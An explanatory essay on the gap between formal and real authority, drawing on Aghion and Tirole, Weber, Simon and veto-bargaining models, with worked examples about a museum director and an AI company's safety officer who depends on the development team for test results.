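# Formal and Real Authority: When the Decision-Maker Depends on Others for Information

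## What is real authority?

Real authority is effective control over a decision. It differs from formal authority, which is the recognised right to make the decision or to overrule whoever makes it. One person often has both, but different people can hold them when the person with formal authority depends on others for knowledge of the matter.

Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) company's rules let its safety officer block the release of any new model. The team that built the latest model tested it, chose which results to include in a short summary, and scheduled the launch for Thursday. She receives the summary on Tuesday. It presents two options, release or cancellation, and recommends release. She can refuse, but she has no results of her own, cannot repeat the tests in two days, and sees nothing alarming in the summary. She has little reason to refuse beyond unease, so she signs.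 The company's records show that she made the decision, although the team had settled it before she opened the summary.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, is the standard analysis of this gap. In their account, formal authority can come from owning an asset, since an owner may decide how others use it, or from a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law. Real authority requires none of these. The safety officer is the overseer, who holds formal authority and whom economists call the principal. The development team is the informed side, or agent, which has the relevant knowledge and makes the proposal. Aghion and Tirole argued that an overseer can always reverse the informed side's choice, but will hold back if the other side knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because anything she picked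 unaided might turn out worse. They call it rubber-stamping when she approves a proposal she cannot judge for this reason.

### From Weber to Aghion and Tirole

The German sociologist Max Weber described the problem early in the twentieth century. In his chapter on bureaucracy from *Economy and Society*, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he likened the political master of a trained civil service to a dilettante facing an expert. Weber thought this was true whether the master was a voting public, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. An absolute monarch could even have less influence than a constitutional one, because he depended on his officials alone for information, while a constitutional king could use public criticism to keep a check on his officials.

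Weber thought that officials work to preserve this advantage. They guard office secrets well beyond what diplomacy or military planning requires, and they resist parliament's attempts to gather expert knowledge through its own inquiries, since a poorly informed parliament is powerless. His example of a ruler's helplessness is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees abolishing serfdom failed because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. The example fits a little awkwardly because Frederick made the decision he wanted and officials did not carry it out, which is disobedience at least as much as a gap in knowledge.

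Weber also thought that rulers could sometimes prevail over their officials. He pointed out that being indispensable does not by itself give anyone power, or slaves would have ruled the economies that ran on their labour. A monarch could replace an inconvenient official with one of the many candidates waiting for promotion, or govern through a council in which one expert kept another in check. The only group Weber named as knowing more than the civil service was private businesses, in their own field. A miscalculation can ruin a firm, whereas an official suffers no consequences for an error in official statistics. Firms can also keep secrets more safely in their books than governments can in their files. Weber concluded that public authorities can influence economic life only within narrow limits, which bears on any government that tries to supervise AI companies.

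In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), Herbert Simon, an American scholar of administration, wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), Simon examined what limits employers and workers would rationally place on the employer's authority. Unlike a sales contract, which settles in advance what the seller will deliver, an employment contract lets the employer choose the task later, within a range Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". For example, a clerk will type whichever letter the manager chooses but will not forge a signature. Simon owed much of this idea to Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote on management.

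In Simon's account, the boss has authority because the worker suspends his own judgement. Aghion and Tirole described the reverse case, in which the superior suspends her judgement and lets a subordinate's decision guide her. By Simon's 1946 test, the superior is then accepting the subordinate's authority.

Aghion and Tirole started from Simon's definition of authority and took their emphasis on knowledge from Weber, who had observed that officials exert substantial control over the administrative machinery even though they own none of the means of administration. To illustrate the gap between formal and real authority, they noted that shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects. A division's plan can therefore pass through every level above it without anyone there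 evaluating it. Similarly, a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Aghion and Tirole presented these examples as common observation and offered no data. They also saw some benefit to the superior in this gap, since subordinates who expect their proposals to stand have more reason to look for good ones.

### How the informed side gains control

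The informed party can gain control of a decision by choosing what to investigate, what to report, which options to offer, or when to bring the matter to the overseer.

A car owner can refuse any repair that a garage proposes, but the mechanic decides which parts to inspect. If he checks the brakes and not the exhaust, the owner never gets to decide whether to repair the exhaust. A team that tests an AI model is in the mechanic's position. It may measure how well the model writes software for a cyberattack but never test it on questions about dangerous viruses. Even if an overseer demands every result and the team hides nothing, the overseer won't learn how the model answers those questions.

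In Aghion and Tirole's account, the party without formal authority chooses which of any findings to pass on. A job applicant does this when he names as referees the three former managers who liked him and leaves out the fourth, who did not. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the receiver can verify, from soft information, which she must take on trust. A degree certificate is hard information, and a referee's opinion that the applicant works well with others is soft. But even hard information protects the employer only against false claims. She can confirm that the certificate is genuine and still not know about a job the applicant left off his résumé.

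Staff who prepare a decision for a minister or a board can rule out options in advance, because they draw up the option menu, the set of alternatives that they put before the decision-maker. An estate agent does the same by showing a couple only three of the flats in town. The safety officer's menu had two options. A trial with a few dozen customers might have been a third, and a month's delay for further tests a fourth. She was free to propose either, but she would have had to know enough about the model and the company's plans to say whether they were practical.

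Finally, real authority depends on timing. Aghion and Tirole give the example of external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Company directors who wait for the annual report are in the same position. In both cases, no time is left for the work that a well-founded objection would need. An overseer can avoid this by starting her own investigation while the informed side is still conducting its own. This usually takes more effort than waiting and building on the finished report, but if she waits and the report comes late, she may not have time to challenge it.

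None of this requires bad faith. A team working overtime may still finish its tests only two days before a launch, and a mechanic may skip the exhaust because exhausts rarely fail on that make of car. Some of these things are also easier for the overseer to notice than others. She knows what day a document arrived, and she may well suspect that a list of two options is too short. An omitted result is harder to spot, but someone in the organisation has it and could produce it if she asked the right question. A test that nobody ran is harder still to notice, because there is no record to ask for.

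### Terms used in the oversight of AI

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, and a frontier developer is a company that builds it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, before or after its release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a capability threshold as a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, that triggers stronger protections or restrictions once a model crosses it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set one such threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. It typically consists of if-then commitments to take given measures if a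 model reaches a given threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies borrowed the format from older industries such as nuclear power.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework.

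An if-then commitment gives the informed side a good deal of influence. Whether the condition is met depends on evaluation results, and METR found that the frameworks commit developers to evaluating their own models. A board or officer with the right to enforce the promised action may therefore have to learn whether the condition is met from the people whose product is at stake. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that the thresholds are often implicit in the measures a company has chosen and do not rest on measurable evidence of harm. This gives whoever reads the test results some freedom in saying whether a model has crossed a threshold.

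### Informed but overruled, informed but unwilling

The release of a dangerous model does not by itself show that the overseer lacked information. Suppose the safety officer had run her own tests, found the danger and refused to sign, but the chief executive had released the model anyway. She would have failed to stop the release because he held the final right to decide, and more information would have helped only if it had persuaded him. A remedy for that case has to change who holds formal authority.

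Or suppose that she found the danger and had the last word, but signed anyway because she feared for her job or because the company would have lost a large contract. Aghion and Tirole describe a milder version of this situation, called contingent delegation. The subordinate may start a project without prior approval, and the superior may stop it later but loses something by doing so. Suppose she would lose 5 by stopping it. If she discovers a better project that would bring her 3, she lets the existing one run, and if the better project would bring her 10, she steps in. She knows what she is giving up when she lets the existing project run, so her restraint doesn't mean she has lost control. Impeachment is similar, since a legislature can take authority back from a president but loses a lot by doing so. Such restraint becomes dangerous when the person who decides bears the loss from stopping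 and other people bear the harm of going on. Protection against dismissal might help in that case, but more test results will not.

An outsider who sees only that the company released the model cannot tell these cases from rubber-stamping. He also needs evidence of what the overseer knew at the time and whether the company would have honored a refusal. An overseer who lacks the power to refuse can also become uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a superior who has given up the right to overrule has less incentive to inform herself, and the same reasoning applies to an officer who expects the chief executive to override her. She may stop reading the test results closely and, a year later, be unable to judge them.

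## When does a superior approve whatever is proposed?

The safety officer approved a model that she could not judge. Aghion and Tirole's small mathematical model of her position gives the conditions under which approving is the best a superior can do. It also explains her ignorance, because the superior and the subordinate each decide how hard to look for information.

### The model

Suppose a museum director (the principal) and a curator (her agent) have an empty gallery and can stage one exhibition or none. The director cares about ticket income and the curator about his standing among scholars. Neither initially knows what any of the several candidate exhibitions would bring, so all look alike. Leaving the gallery empty is worth zero to both. At least one candidate would be a disaster for the director, and at least one would be a disaster for the curator, so neither would pick blindly.

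The director gets a benefit B if her favourite goes ahead, and the curator gets b if his does. On average, the director gets αB from the curator's favourite, and the curator gets βb from hers. The numbers α and β, which are greater than 0 and at most 1, measure congruence. In the simplest version of the model, only two candidates are worth considering. The director gets B from one and nothing from the other, the curator gets b from one and nothing from the other, and α and β both equal the probability that the two people have the same favourite.

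The director, who is the principal, first decides whether she or the curator will hold formal authority. Both then investigate the candidates. The director learns every candidate's payoffs with probability E, at a cost of g_P(E), and otherwise learns nothing. The curator does the same with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e). For both, each extra point of probability costs more than the one before. Whoever lacks formal authority then reports as much of what they found as they like, and whoever holds it chooses.

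Suppose the director has kept formal authority. If her research succeeds, she picks her favourite and has no use for the curator's advice. If hers fails and his succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she accepts, since it is worth αB to her on average and an empty gallery is worth nothing. That is rubber-stamping, and the curator then has real authority. If both fail, the gallery stays empty. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the two expected payoffs:

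Director: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Curator: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

Each of them keeps looking until a little more probability of success costs as much as it brings in:

Director: (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

Curator: (1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The right-hand sides are marginal costs. The left-hand side of the director's condition is her gain from learning the payoffs herself, which is the B she would get for certain minus the αeB she could expect from relying on the curator. She therefore searches less when he is diligent or when they want similar things. The curator's research matters only if hers fails, which happens with probability 1 − E, so he has less reason to search when she searches harder.

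Most of Aghion and Tirole's results follow from this discouragement. They contrast it with ordinary monitoring, such as a tax audit, where both sides know in advance what counts as cheating and closer checks improve behavior. But nobody knows in advance which exhibition is the right one, and the director's checking makes the curator's effort more likely to be wasted.

### A worked example

Suppose B and b both equal 1, α and β both equal 0.5, and the costs are E² for the director and 0.625e² for the curator. The marginal costs are then 2E and 1.25e, so the two conditions become 1 − 0.5e = 2E and 1 − E = 1.25e. Both hold when E = 0.375 and e = 0.5, where each side of the first condition equals 0.75 and each side of the second equals 0.625.

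An exhibition goes ahead with probability 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.69. The probability that it goes ahead and the curator chose it is about 0.31, so he chooses about 45% of the exhibitions the museum stages, although the director could overrule him on every one.

If the director's cost of learning doubles to 2E², E falls to 1/6, e rises to 2/3, and the curator decides about 77% of the exhibitions. Yet the director's payoff only falls from 0.391 to 0.389. If the curator's effort had stayed at e = 0.5, her payoff would have been at most 0.320. His extra work makes up for almost all of her loss because half of what he proposes is what she would have wanted.

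She could also give him formal authority. He then stages his favourite whenever he finds it, and takes her suggestion only when his research fails and hers succeeds. Her condition becomes (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and his becomes (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e). With the original costs, E drops to 0.125, e rises to 0.75, and the director's payoff is again 0.391.

| | E | e | Exhibition goes ahead | Curator's share of choices | Director's payoff | Curator's payoff |
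|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director decides, cost E² | 0.375 | 0.50 | 69% | 45% | 0.391 | 0.344 |
| Director decides, cost 2E² | 0.167 | 0.67 | 72% | 77% | 0.389 | 0.361 |
| Curator decides, cost E² | 0.125 | 0.75 | 78% | 96% | 0.391 | 0.414 |

Keeping and giving up formal authority tie because congruence was set at exactly 0.5. At 0.6 the director does better by handing over the decision (0.459 against 0.433), and at 0.4 she does better by keeping it (0.354 against 0.319). *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2014), a survey of this literature, states the general result that the principal should delegate when congruence is above a cut-off level and keep authority when it is below.

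Aghion and Tirole predicted from their model that a superior should hand over decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate. She should keep decisions that she already understands well from experience, and those where the subordinate's favourite option is likely to hurt the rest of the organisation. They thought this fitted how companies leave purchasing to divisions but keep advertising and union negotiations at headquarters, but said that only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

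Delegation can also backfire. Suppose the curator already knows of an exhibition that would bring him 0.6 and lose the museum money. If he holds formal authority, he can always choose it, so research can gain him only 0.4 more, and his effort falls to 0.32, below the 0.5 he put in when the director decided. Aghion and Tirole propose forbidding the harmful project in advance, or keeping a veto if the harm becomes known only later.

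### When the harm falls on other people

When the director's cost of learning doubles, she loses control, but her payoff barely falls and the curator's rises. Their joint payoff increases from 0.734 to 0.750, so her loss of control is harmless if only the two of them are counted.

But neither payoff includes the effects on anyone else. Suppose people outside the museum suffer a harm h whenever the curator stages something the director would not have picked. With congruence at 0.5, half of his choices cause this harm, so the chance of harm rises from about 16% to 28%. The outsiders' expected loss grows by 0.12h, which outweighs the joint gain of 0.016 once h exceeds about 0.13, roughly an eighth of what a favourite exhibition is worth to the person who wants it. The director would have no reason to check more closely, since her own payoff has hardly changed. Similarly, a board whose members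 bear little of the harm from a dangerous AI model could be content to know less than it should.

A principal who had to pay for the damage would take it into account. Aghion and Tirole discuss the legal doctrine of vicarious liability, under which a principal who could have intervened is liable for harm that her agent cannot afford to compensate. They note that legal specialists increasingly wanted this liability to depend also on real authority, so that directors and parent companies would owe more if they supervised fewer activities and could therefore watch each more closely. But a firm may respond by spinning off its risky activities into separate companies for which it is no longer liable.

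### What gives a subordinate more control

A superior with more people to supervise has less attention for each. If the director oversees two curators and her cost depends on her total effort, (E₁ + E₂)², then splitting her attention evenly gives the same E of 1/6 and e of 2/3 as doubling her cost did with one curator. Aghion and Tirole argued that the best-run organisation is always overloaded, in the sense that its last recruit would not be worth hiring if nobody's behaviour changed. He is worth hiring because his presence keeps the boss too busy to interfere with the others, who work harder as a result. The boss couldn't get the same effect by promising to work less, because nothing would hold her to the promise.

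Software that prepares decisions also saves a manager's attention. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the 1997 distinction to AI decision support, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off. The gain in initiative that compensated the museum director may be missing here, because a program does not search harder when the manager stops checking.

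Urgency has a similar effect to overload. Suppose the director can start checking only after she receives the proposal, and an exhibition earns money each day until the tourist season ends. Her own favourite would earn B a day and the curator's, on average, half of that. If a day of checking has a 5% chance of revealing her favourite, it costs her 0.5B in lost income and offers a 5% chance of earning an extra 0.5B on every remaining day. The expected gain equals the cost when 20 days are left. With less time than that, she approves without checking. If she trusted the curator more, with α at 0.8, she would approve without checking whenever fewer than 80 days were left.

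Aghion and Tirole also wondered whether an agent might delay a proposal on purpose to leave the principal less time to check it. Only an agent whose project doesn't suit the principal would have a reason to do this, so she should check late proposals more carefully. Aghion and Tirole didn't develop the idea.

Having more superiors can lead to less checking. Suppose two partners own the museum equally, each gets half the director's benefit, and each can investigate at a cost of E². Either would pass on what she learned, so each has an incentive to leave the work to the other. Each has about a 15% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of them learns the payoffs is 28%, compared with 37.5% for a sole director. This result depends on the cost function, and two people can find out more than one if the cost of each person's effort soon rises steeply.

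When superiors want different things, each has more reason to do her own research and is more likely to use a veto. But in a more collegial arrangement, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

Performance pay also raises the curator's real authority. If he gets a share of the ticket income, he works harder to find an exhibition, and the director, who keeps less of the income, has less reason to check. A small bonus leaves his choice unchanged, but if the bonus exceeds what his own favourite is worth to him, he recommends hers every time, and she loses nothing by not checking. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. Head office relied on budgets and bonuses for the mature businesses but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. A bonus can replace supervision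 only where someone can measure what the superior cares about, which is difficult when she cares about avoiding a rare disaster.

### Why a subordinate may keep his superior uninformed

So far the curator has only been able to report on finished research. Suppose he also has old notes that would make the director's own research easier. Sharing them would raise E, so he has to decide whether he wants that.

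His payoff is Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e). If E rises slightly, he gains βb in the extra cases where she now decides and loses the eb he would have expected in those cases had she stayed uninformed. His own effort also changes a little, but he had already set it at the best level, so a small change doesn't affect his payoff. His net gain is (β − e)b per unit of E, so he wants a better-informed superior only if β is greater than e.

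In the museum with the high cost of 2E², e is 2/3 and β is 0.5. If the subordinate's notes would lower the director's cost to E², sharing them would reduce his payoff from 0.361 to 0.344, so he withholds them. If β were 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, sharing them would raise his payoff from 0.411 to 0.456. Neither side's effort depends on β when the director decides, so the only difference is how much he likes what she would choose.

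If the curator holds formal authority, he always gains from her knowing more, because her knowledge affects the outcome only when his own research has failed, and she cannot use it against him. Aghion and Tirole concluded that when the two sides' aims differ widely, an agent who cannot be overruled communicates more than one who can. But they added that an independent agent who is almost sure to find what he wants may not bother to communicate if doing so takes effort, and that one who responds to money might bargain for more by hiding that the two sides agree.

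Giving a safety officer a veto to protect the public can undermine that goal, because it gives the development team a reason not to brief her early. That reason is strongest when the team is very likely to know the answer and dislikes what she would decide.

### Why a promise not to overrule is fragile

A director who values the curator's initiative might keep formal authority but promise not to use it. As with contingent delegation, she would be holding back deliberately. Aghion and Tirole thought a patient superior who deals with many subordinates could build a reputation for intervening only on important matters.

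George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy examined such promises in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They argued that delegation inside a firm is usually informal because headquarters still has to sign off on decisions. As Aghion and colleagues summarise it, how much a firm really delegates depends on a repeated game, in which headquarters has to resist overriding a plant manager now so that he will trust it not to do so later.

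The director can be strongly tempted to overrule the curator. With congruence at 0.6, leaving him alone is worth about 0.027 more to her per exhibition than keeping control, provided he believes she won't interfere. Suppose both have done their research and they disagree. In the simplest version of the model, his choice is worth nothing to her and hers is worth 1. If she overrules him, she gains 1 now, but if no curator ever trusts her again, she loses 0.027 on each later exhibition. Even if she is perfectly patient, she must expect about 38 more exhibitions for keeping her word to be worthwhile.

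A written contract may not solve this. Aghion and colleagues report a point by the economists Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont that courts generally will not enforce agreements between parties inside the same firm, so an owner who delegates a decision can take it back at any time. *Transferable Control* (2003) uses the term "transferable control" for control that one party can hand to another but cannot commit to hand over. A transfer can still last if the owner handed over information along with the decision, since she cannot take the information back, or if she fears that an aggrieved subordinate will quietly do damage. Universities are an exception to the legal rule, since tenure contracts protect academics' freedom to choose their research.

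A safety officer's veto has the same weakness if the chief executive granted it. The chief executive is most tempted to withdraw the veto when the officer blocks a valuable release. A company may face few decisions that large, so he has little reason to preserve trust for future ones.

### Testing the assumptions

The 1997 model takes congruence as given, though Aghion and Tirole acknowledged that a principal could influence it through recruitment, training and career design. *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control* (Rantakari 2010) lets the employee choose what kind of idea to develop. A manager and an employee each produce an idea and decide how much effort to put into making it valuable to the firm and how much into making it rewarding for the employee. The manager then sees both ideas and picks the one that is better for the firm.

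If the boss puts in almost no work, the employee pursues pet projects because he knows she will have nothing better to choose. As her ideas improve, he makes his own more useful to the firm to compete with her. Beyond some point, he sees too little chance of having his idea chosen and gives up. Moderate involvement by the boss therefore increases initiative, the reverse of Aghion and Tirole's result. The outcome is worst when she is involved enough to discourage him but not good enough to produce strong ideas herself. Rantakari found that the boss should never give up formal authority as long as the employee is at least as good at producing ideas as she is.

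In Rantakari's model, an employee whose proposals always go through may have no real authority, because he may be proposing only what he knows the boss will accept. This makes it harder to tell who is in control. A committee that has approved every request for five years could be a rubber stamp, or it could have standards that everyone has learned. The pressure on the employee depends on the manager being able to see how good each idea is, so it would not help a safety officer who could not tell a sound test report from a poor one.

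In the 1997 model, the director learns either the payoff of every candidate or nothing. If she learns the payoffs, the curator's research is useless. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024), the agent instead finds an idea and the principal then investigates it, so her work builds on his. The chance that she will reject something he wants discourages him, but the chance that she will catch a flaw that would have hurt them both makes his work more worthwhile. Her scrutiny motivates him if the ideas she would reject would, on average, have been bad for him too.

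At Apple, Steve Jobs once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one, and designers there often said that his interventions motivated them. An example from one unusual chief executive can't establish how often interventions have this effect. But it suggests that a development team may welcome a review that could save it from releasing a faulty model, and resent one that mainly delays sound models.

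Finally, the curator can conceal evidence but cannot fake it. Wouter Dessein's 2002 model, which Aghion and colleagues describe, has no research stage. The agent already has information and can distort it when he reports it, so a principal who keeps the decision gets distorted advice. Dessein found that she often does better to let the agent decide, especially if his bias is small and he knows much more than she does. Giving up control lets her make full use of what he already knows, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model it keeps him working.

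The director's rubber-stamping in the museum example also depends on the assumption that the curator's favourite is, on average, better for her than an empty gallery. Aghion and Tirole noted in a footnote that if he might propose something worse for her than doing nothing, she could refuse to approve anything until he showed her evidence ruling that out.

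## Does a veto help someone who cannot judge the proposal?

The museum director lost nothing, on average, by approving the curator's proposals unseen. Aghion and Tirole noted that this changes if a proposal might be worse for her than an empty gallery.

Suppose the curator is choosing between Dutch drawings, Roman glass and borrowed paintings so expensive to insure that the museum would lose money. The director cannot tell which proposals are sound, but she can refuse any proposal until he shows her evidence that rules out a loss, such as an insurer's quotation. If he has the quotation, he will produce it, because otherwise the gallery stays empty. She then approves the exhibition without knowing whether the drawings or the glass would have suited her better. Her veto protects her from the loss but leaves the choice between the two sound exhibitions to him.

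This works only with hard information. If the curator could only give his word, he would also give it for the paintings if they were his favourite.

### The approval threshold

Suppose that releasing a safe AI model is worth +1 to the safety officer, releasing an unsafe one is worth −9, and releasing nothing is worth 0. If the model is safe with probability p, approving it is worth

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

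on average. This is at least zero when p is 0.9 or more, so she should approve only if she is at least 90% sure that the model is safe. More generally, if a safe release brings a gain G and an unsafe one a loss L, the threshold is L/(G + L). With a loss of 99, it would be 0.99. The director had no average loss to fear, so her threshold was zero.

If the officer thinks the model is safe with probability 0.72, approving it is worth −1.8, and she should refuse even though the model is probably safe. The team then has to supply evidence if it wants a release. Suppose the team runs a test that every safe model passes and that catches 80% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 720 are safe and pass, and 56 of the 280 unsafe ones also pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of safety to 720/776, or about 93%, and she approves. If the test caught only half of the unsafe models,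 a pass would raise the probability to about 84%, and she would still refuse.

With the better test, her expected payoff is about 0.22, compared with 0 if she always refuses and −1.8 if she always approves. So the veto helps her even though she cannot test the model herself. But she has to know how many unsafe models the test misses, and the team still chooses which test to run. If no convincing test exists, she has to refuse, and there is a 72% chance that the model she blocks is safe.

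### When refusing is costly

The threshold for approval falls if refusing harms the officer. Suppose she loses 2 by refusing, perhaps because the chief executive will hold it against her. She now approves when 10p − 9 is at least −2, so the probability that the model is safe need only be 0.7. She therefore approves the model with a 72% chance of being safe without further evidence. She understands the risk correctly, but refusing would be worse for her.

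The threshold also falls if other people bear most of the harm. If she gets the full benefit of a safe release but bears only a tenth of the damage from an unsafe one, she approves whenever the probability that the release is safe is above about 0.47.

Refusing a proposal close to a deadline can cause a loss that refusing earlier would not have caused. Suppose a large customer will leave on Friday unless it has the new model, and losing the customer is worth −2 to the officer. A month earlier, she could have refused, waited three weeks for a better test and still met the deadline. If the team brings her the proposal on Wednesday, she will approve it, because approval is worth −1.8 and refusal means losing the customer. The team then gets its release without gathering any more evidence. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that an agent who delays a proposal also postpones his own project, so he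 gains by waiting only if the lower risk of being overruled makes up for the postponement.

Procedure can also favour the proposer by treating silence as consent. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) describes two procedures the British parliament uses to review delegated legislation. The affirmative procedure requires parliament's explicit approval, while under the negative procedure the legislation becomes law unless parliament rejects it within 40 days. Proposals that an overseer has no time to read therefore fail under the affirmative procedure and pass under the negative one.

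### When the default is bad

The default is what happens if the overseer does not approve. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how much power a bad default gives to whoever drafts the proposal. They considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget he can get and must put it to a local referendum. Voters can only accept or reject his proposal, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

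Their model has many voters, but one is enough to show how it works. Suppose the overseer's ideal budget is 4, the proposer's is 10, and she cares only about how far the result is from 4. If the default is 0, refusing leaves her 4 away from her ideal. She will therefore accept anything up to 8, which is also 4 away, so he proposes 8. If the default is 2, the most she will accept is 6, and if it is 4, she will accept nothing above 4.

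The veto helps her, because without it she would have had to accept 10. With a default of 0, however, the result is twice what she wanted and no better for her than rejection. Everyone in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows exactly what each budget would bring, so this result is not due to ignorance.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters can even be better off if the official may raise some tax without asking them, because he can no longer threaten them with no spending at all. Romer and Rosenthal also considered a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and would have to demolish the old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for its replacement, although under standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. Similarly, if a company runs an older AI model with a known security flaw, its safety officer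 will accept more risk in the replacement when the flaw is more serious, unless she can insist that someone repair the old model.

For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that zero-base budgeting would restrain American federal agencies. Under a proposal then before Congress, programmes would have had to justify their whole budget from scratch every five years. If Congress was unwilling to let a programme end, a default budget of zero would help the agency ask for more.

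School budget votes in Oregon provided a test of the model. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposal was often left with very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This supports the model, though school referendums are a simple setting that fits its assumptions unusually well. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts a very restrictive structure on the political process.

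One such restriction is the limit to a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can make a series of proposals, each adapted to what the voters have approved so far. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the original default was. This result applies to bodies with several voters, such as boards, where a different majority can approve each step. A single overseer never has to accept anything she likes less than the default.

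### Amending the proposal

A veto lets its holder approve or refuse a proposal but not amend it. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) notes that boards of directors often have only a veto. In the budget example, the overseer knew what she wanted, so with a right to amend she would change 8 to 4. An overseer who has to work out the right budget from the proposal may do better without that right.

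*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) uses this idea to explain why the US House of Representatives often gives up its right to amend a committee's bill. The model also fits a school that needs repairs. The right amount to spend is anywhere from $0 to $100,000, with every amount equally likely. The head teacher knows the right amount but always wants $10,000 more. The board knows about this bias and wants to spend exactly what is needed.

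If the board can amend his request, it will cut 60 to 50. He expects this and asks for 70, the board allows for that too, and soon it can't learn anything from the exact figure. At best, it can learn from his request whether the school needs more or less than 30. It then spends the midpoint of that range, which is 65 if the school needs more and 15 if it needs less.

Now suppose the board can only approve or refuse the head's request. If it refuses, it spends 50, the amount it would have chosen with no information. If the school needs 20, the head asks for 30. The board works out the true need and approves, because it would rather spend 30 than 50. If the school needs 90, he asks for 100 and gets it. Requests between 50 and 90 fail because the board suspects that the default would be closer to the real need. A veto therefore loses some information, but less than a right to amend does.

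The table gives the typical error under each arrangement, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap between what the board spends and what the school needs.

| Arrangement | Typical error (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|
| Board decides with no information | 28.9 |
| Board can amend the request | 17.6 |
| Board can only approve or refuse, default 50 | 12.4 |
| Head teacher decides alone | 10.0 |
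| Board can only approve or refuse, default 90 | 9.3 |

The head also has more reason to find out what the school needs if the board cannot amend. With these numbers, knowing the true amount is worth about two-thirds more to him under the veto with a default of 50 than under a right to amend. But if he wanted to exceed the true need by more than about 16 thousand, and had studied the matter under either rule, the board would make smaller errors with a right to amend. Gilligan and Krehbiel similarly concluded that the House gains from giving up its right to amend only if the committee's aims are close enough to its own.

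The last row of the table follows an example of Mylovanov's. A default of 90 works as a cap. If the head asks for 60, the board knows that the school needs 50 and approves, since 60 is closer to that than 90. If he asks for more than 90, the board refuses and spends 90. Mylovanov proved that, under certain conditions, a veto with a well-chosen default can match any result the principal could get by fixing the permitted choices in advance. This requires that the board can set the default and cannot reduce the head's request afterwards. If the default were 50, the board would do better to let the head decide.

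These errors are averages over modest sums. A veto can have another advantage over delegation when some proposals are bad enough for the overseer to refuse. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that a veto is better if low-quality proposals are likely enough and the veto makes the agent drop those he would otherwise carry out.

Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that the committee's knowledge is equally useful for every policy. Hirsch and Shotts, in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power* (2012), examined work that improves only the proposal it was done for. For example, research on how to run a public health insurance plan is of no use to a legislator who wants a fully private system. If the legislature changes the proposal, it loses the benefit of that work. The committee can therefore win support for a bill that favors its own preferences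 by making the bill good, and it works hardest when the legislature is free to amend. When work is specific to one proposal, a legislature never gains by giving up the right to amend.

Their legislators can see how good a bill is, but the safety officer cannot tell how good a release plan is. If she amends the plan by removing a usage limit or connecting the model to another system, the team's tests may no longer apply, and she may not notice.

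### Demanding further options

An overseer might also have the right to demand more options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who does not know what the veto holder wants and offers her a menu to avoid a refusal. Under reasonable conditions, his best menu contains every option between the default and his own ideal. In the budget example, she could then choose any figure from 0 to 10 and would take 4, so he would lose most of his advantage.

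A veto holder can sometimes get a similar result by refusing and waiting for a better offer. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) found that if both sides are patient, her private knowledge of what she wants can largely cancel the proposer's power. Under some conditions, though, the proposer does as well as if he could commit in advance to his later offers.

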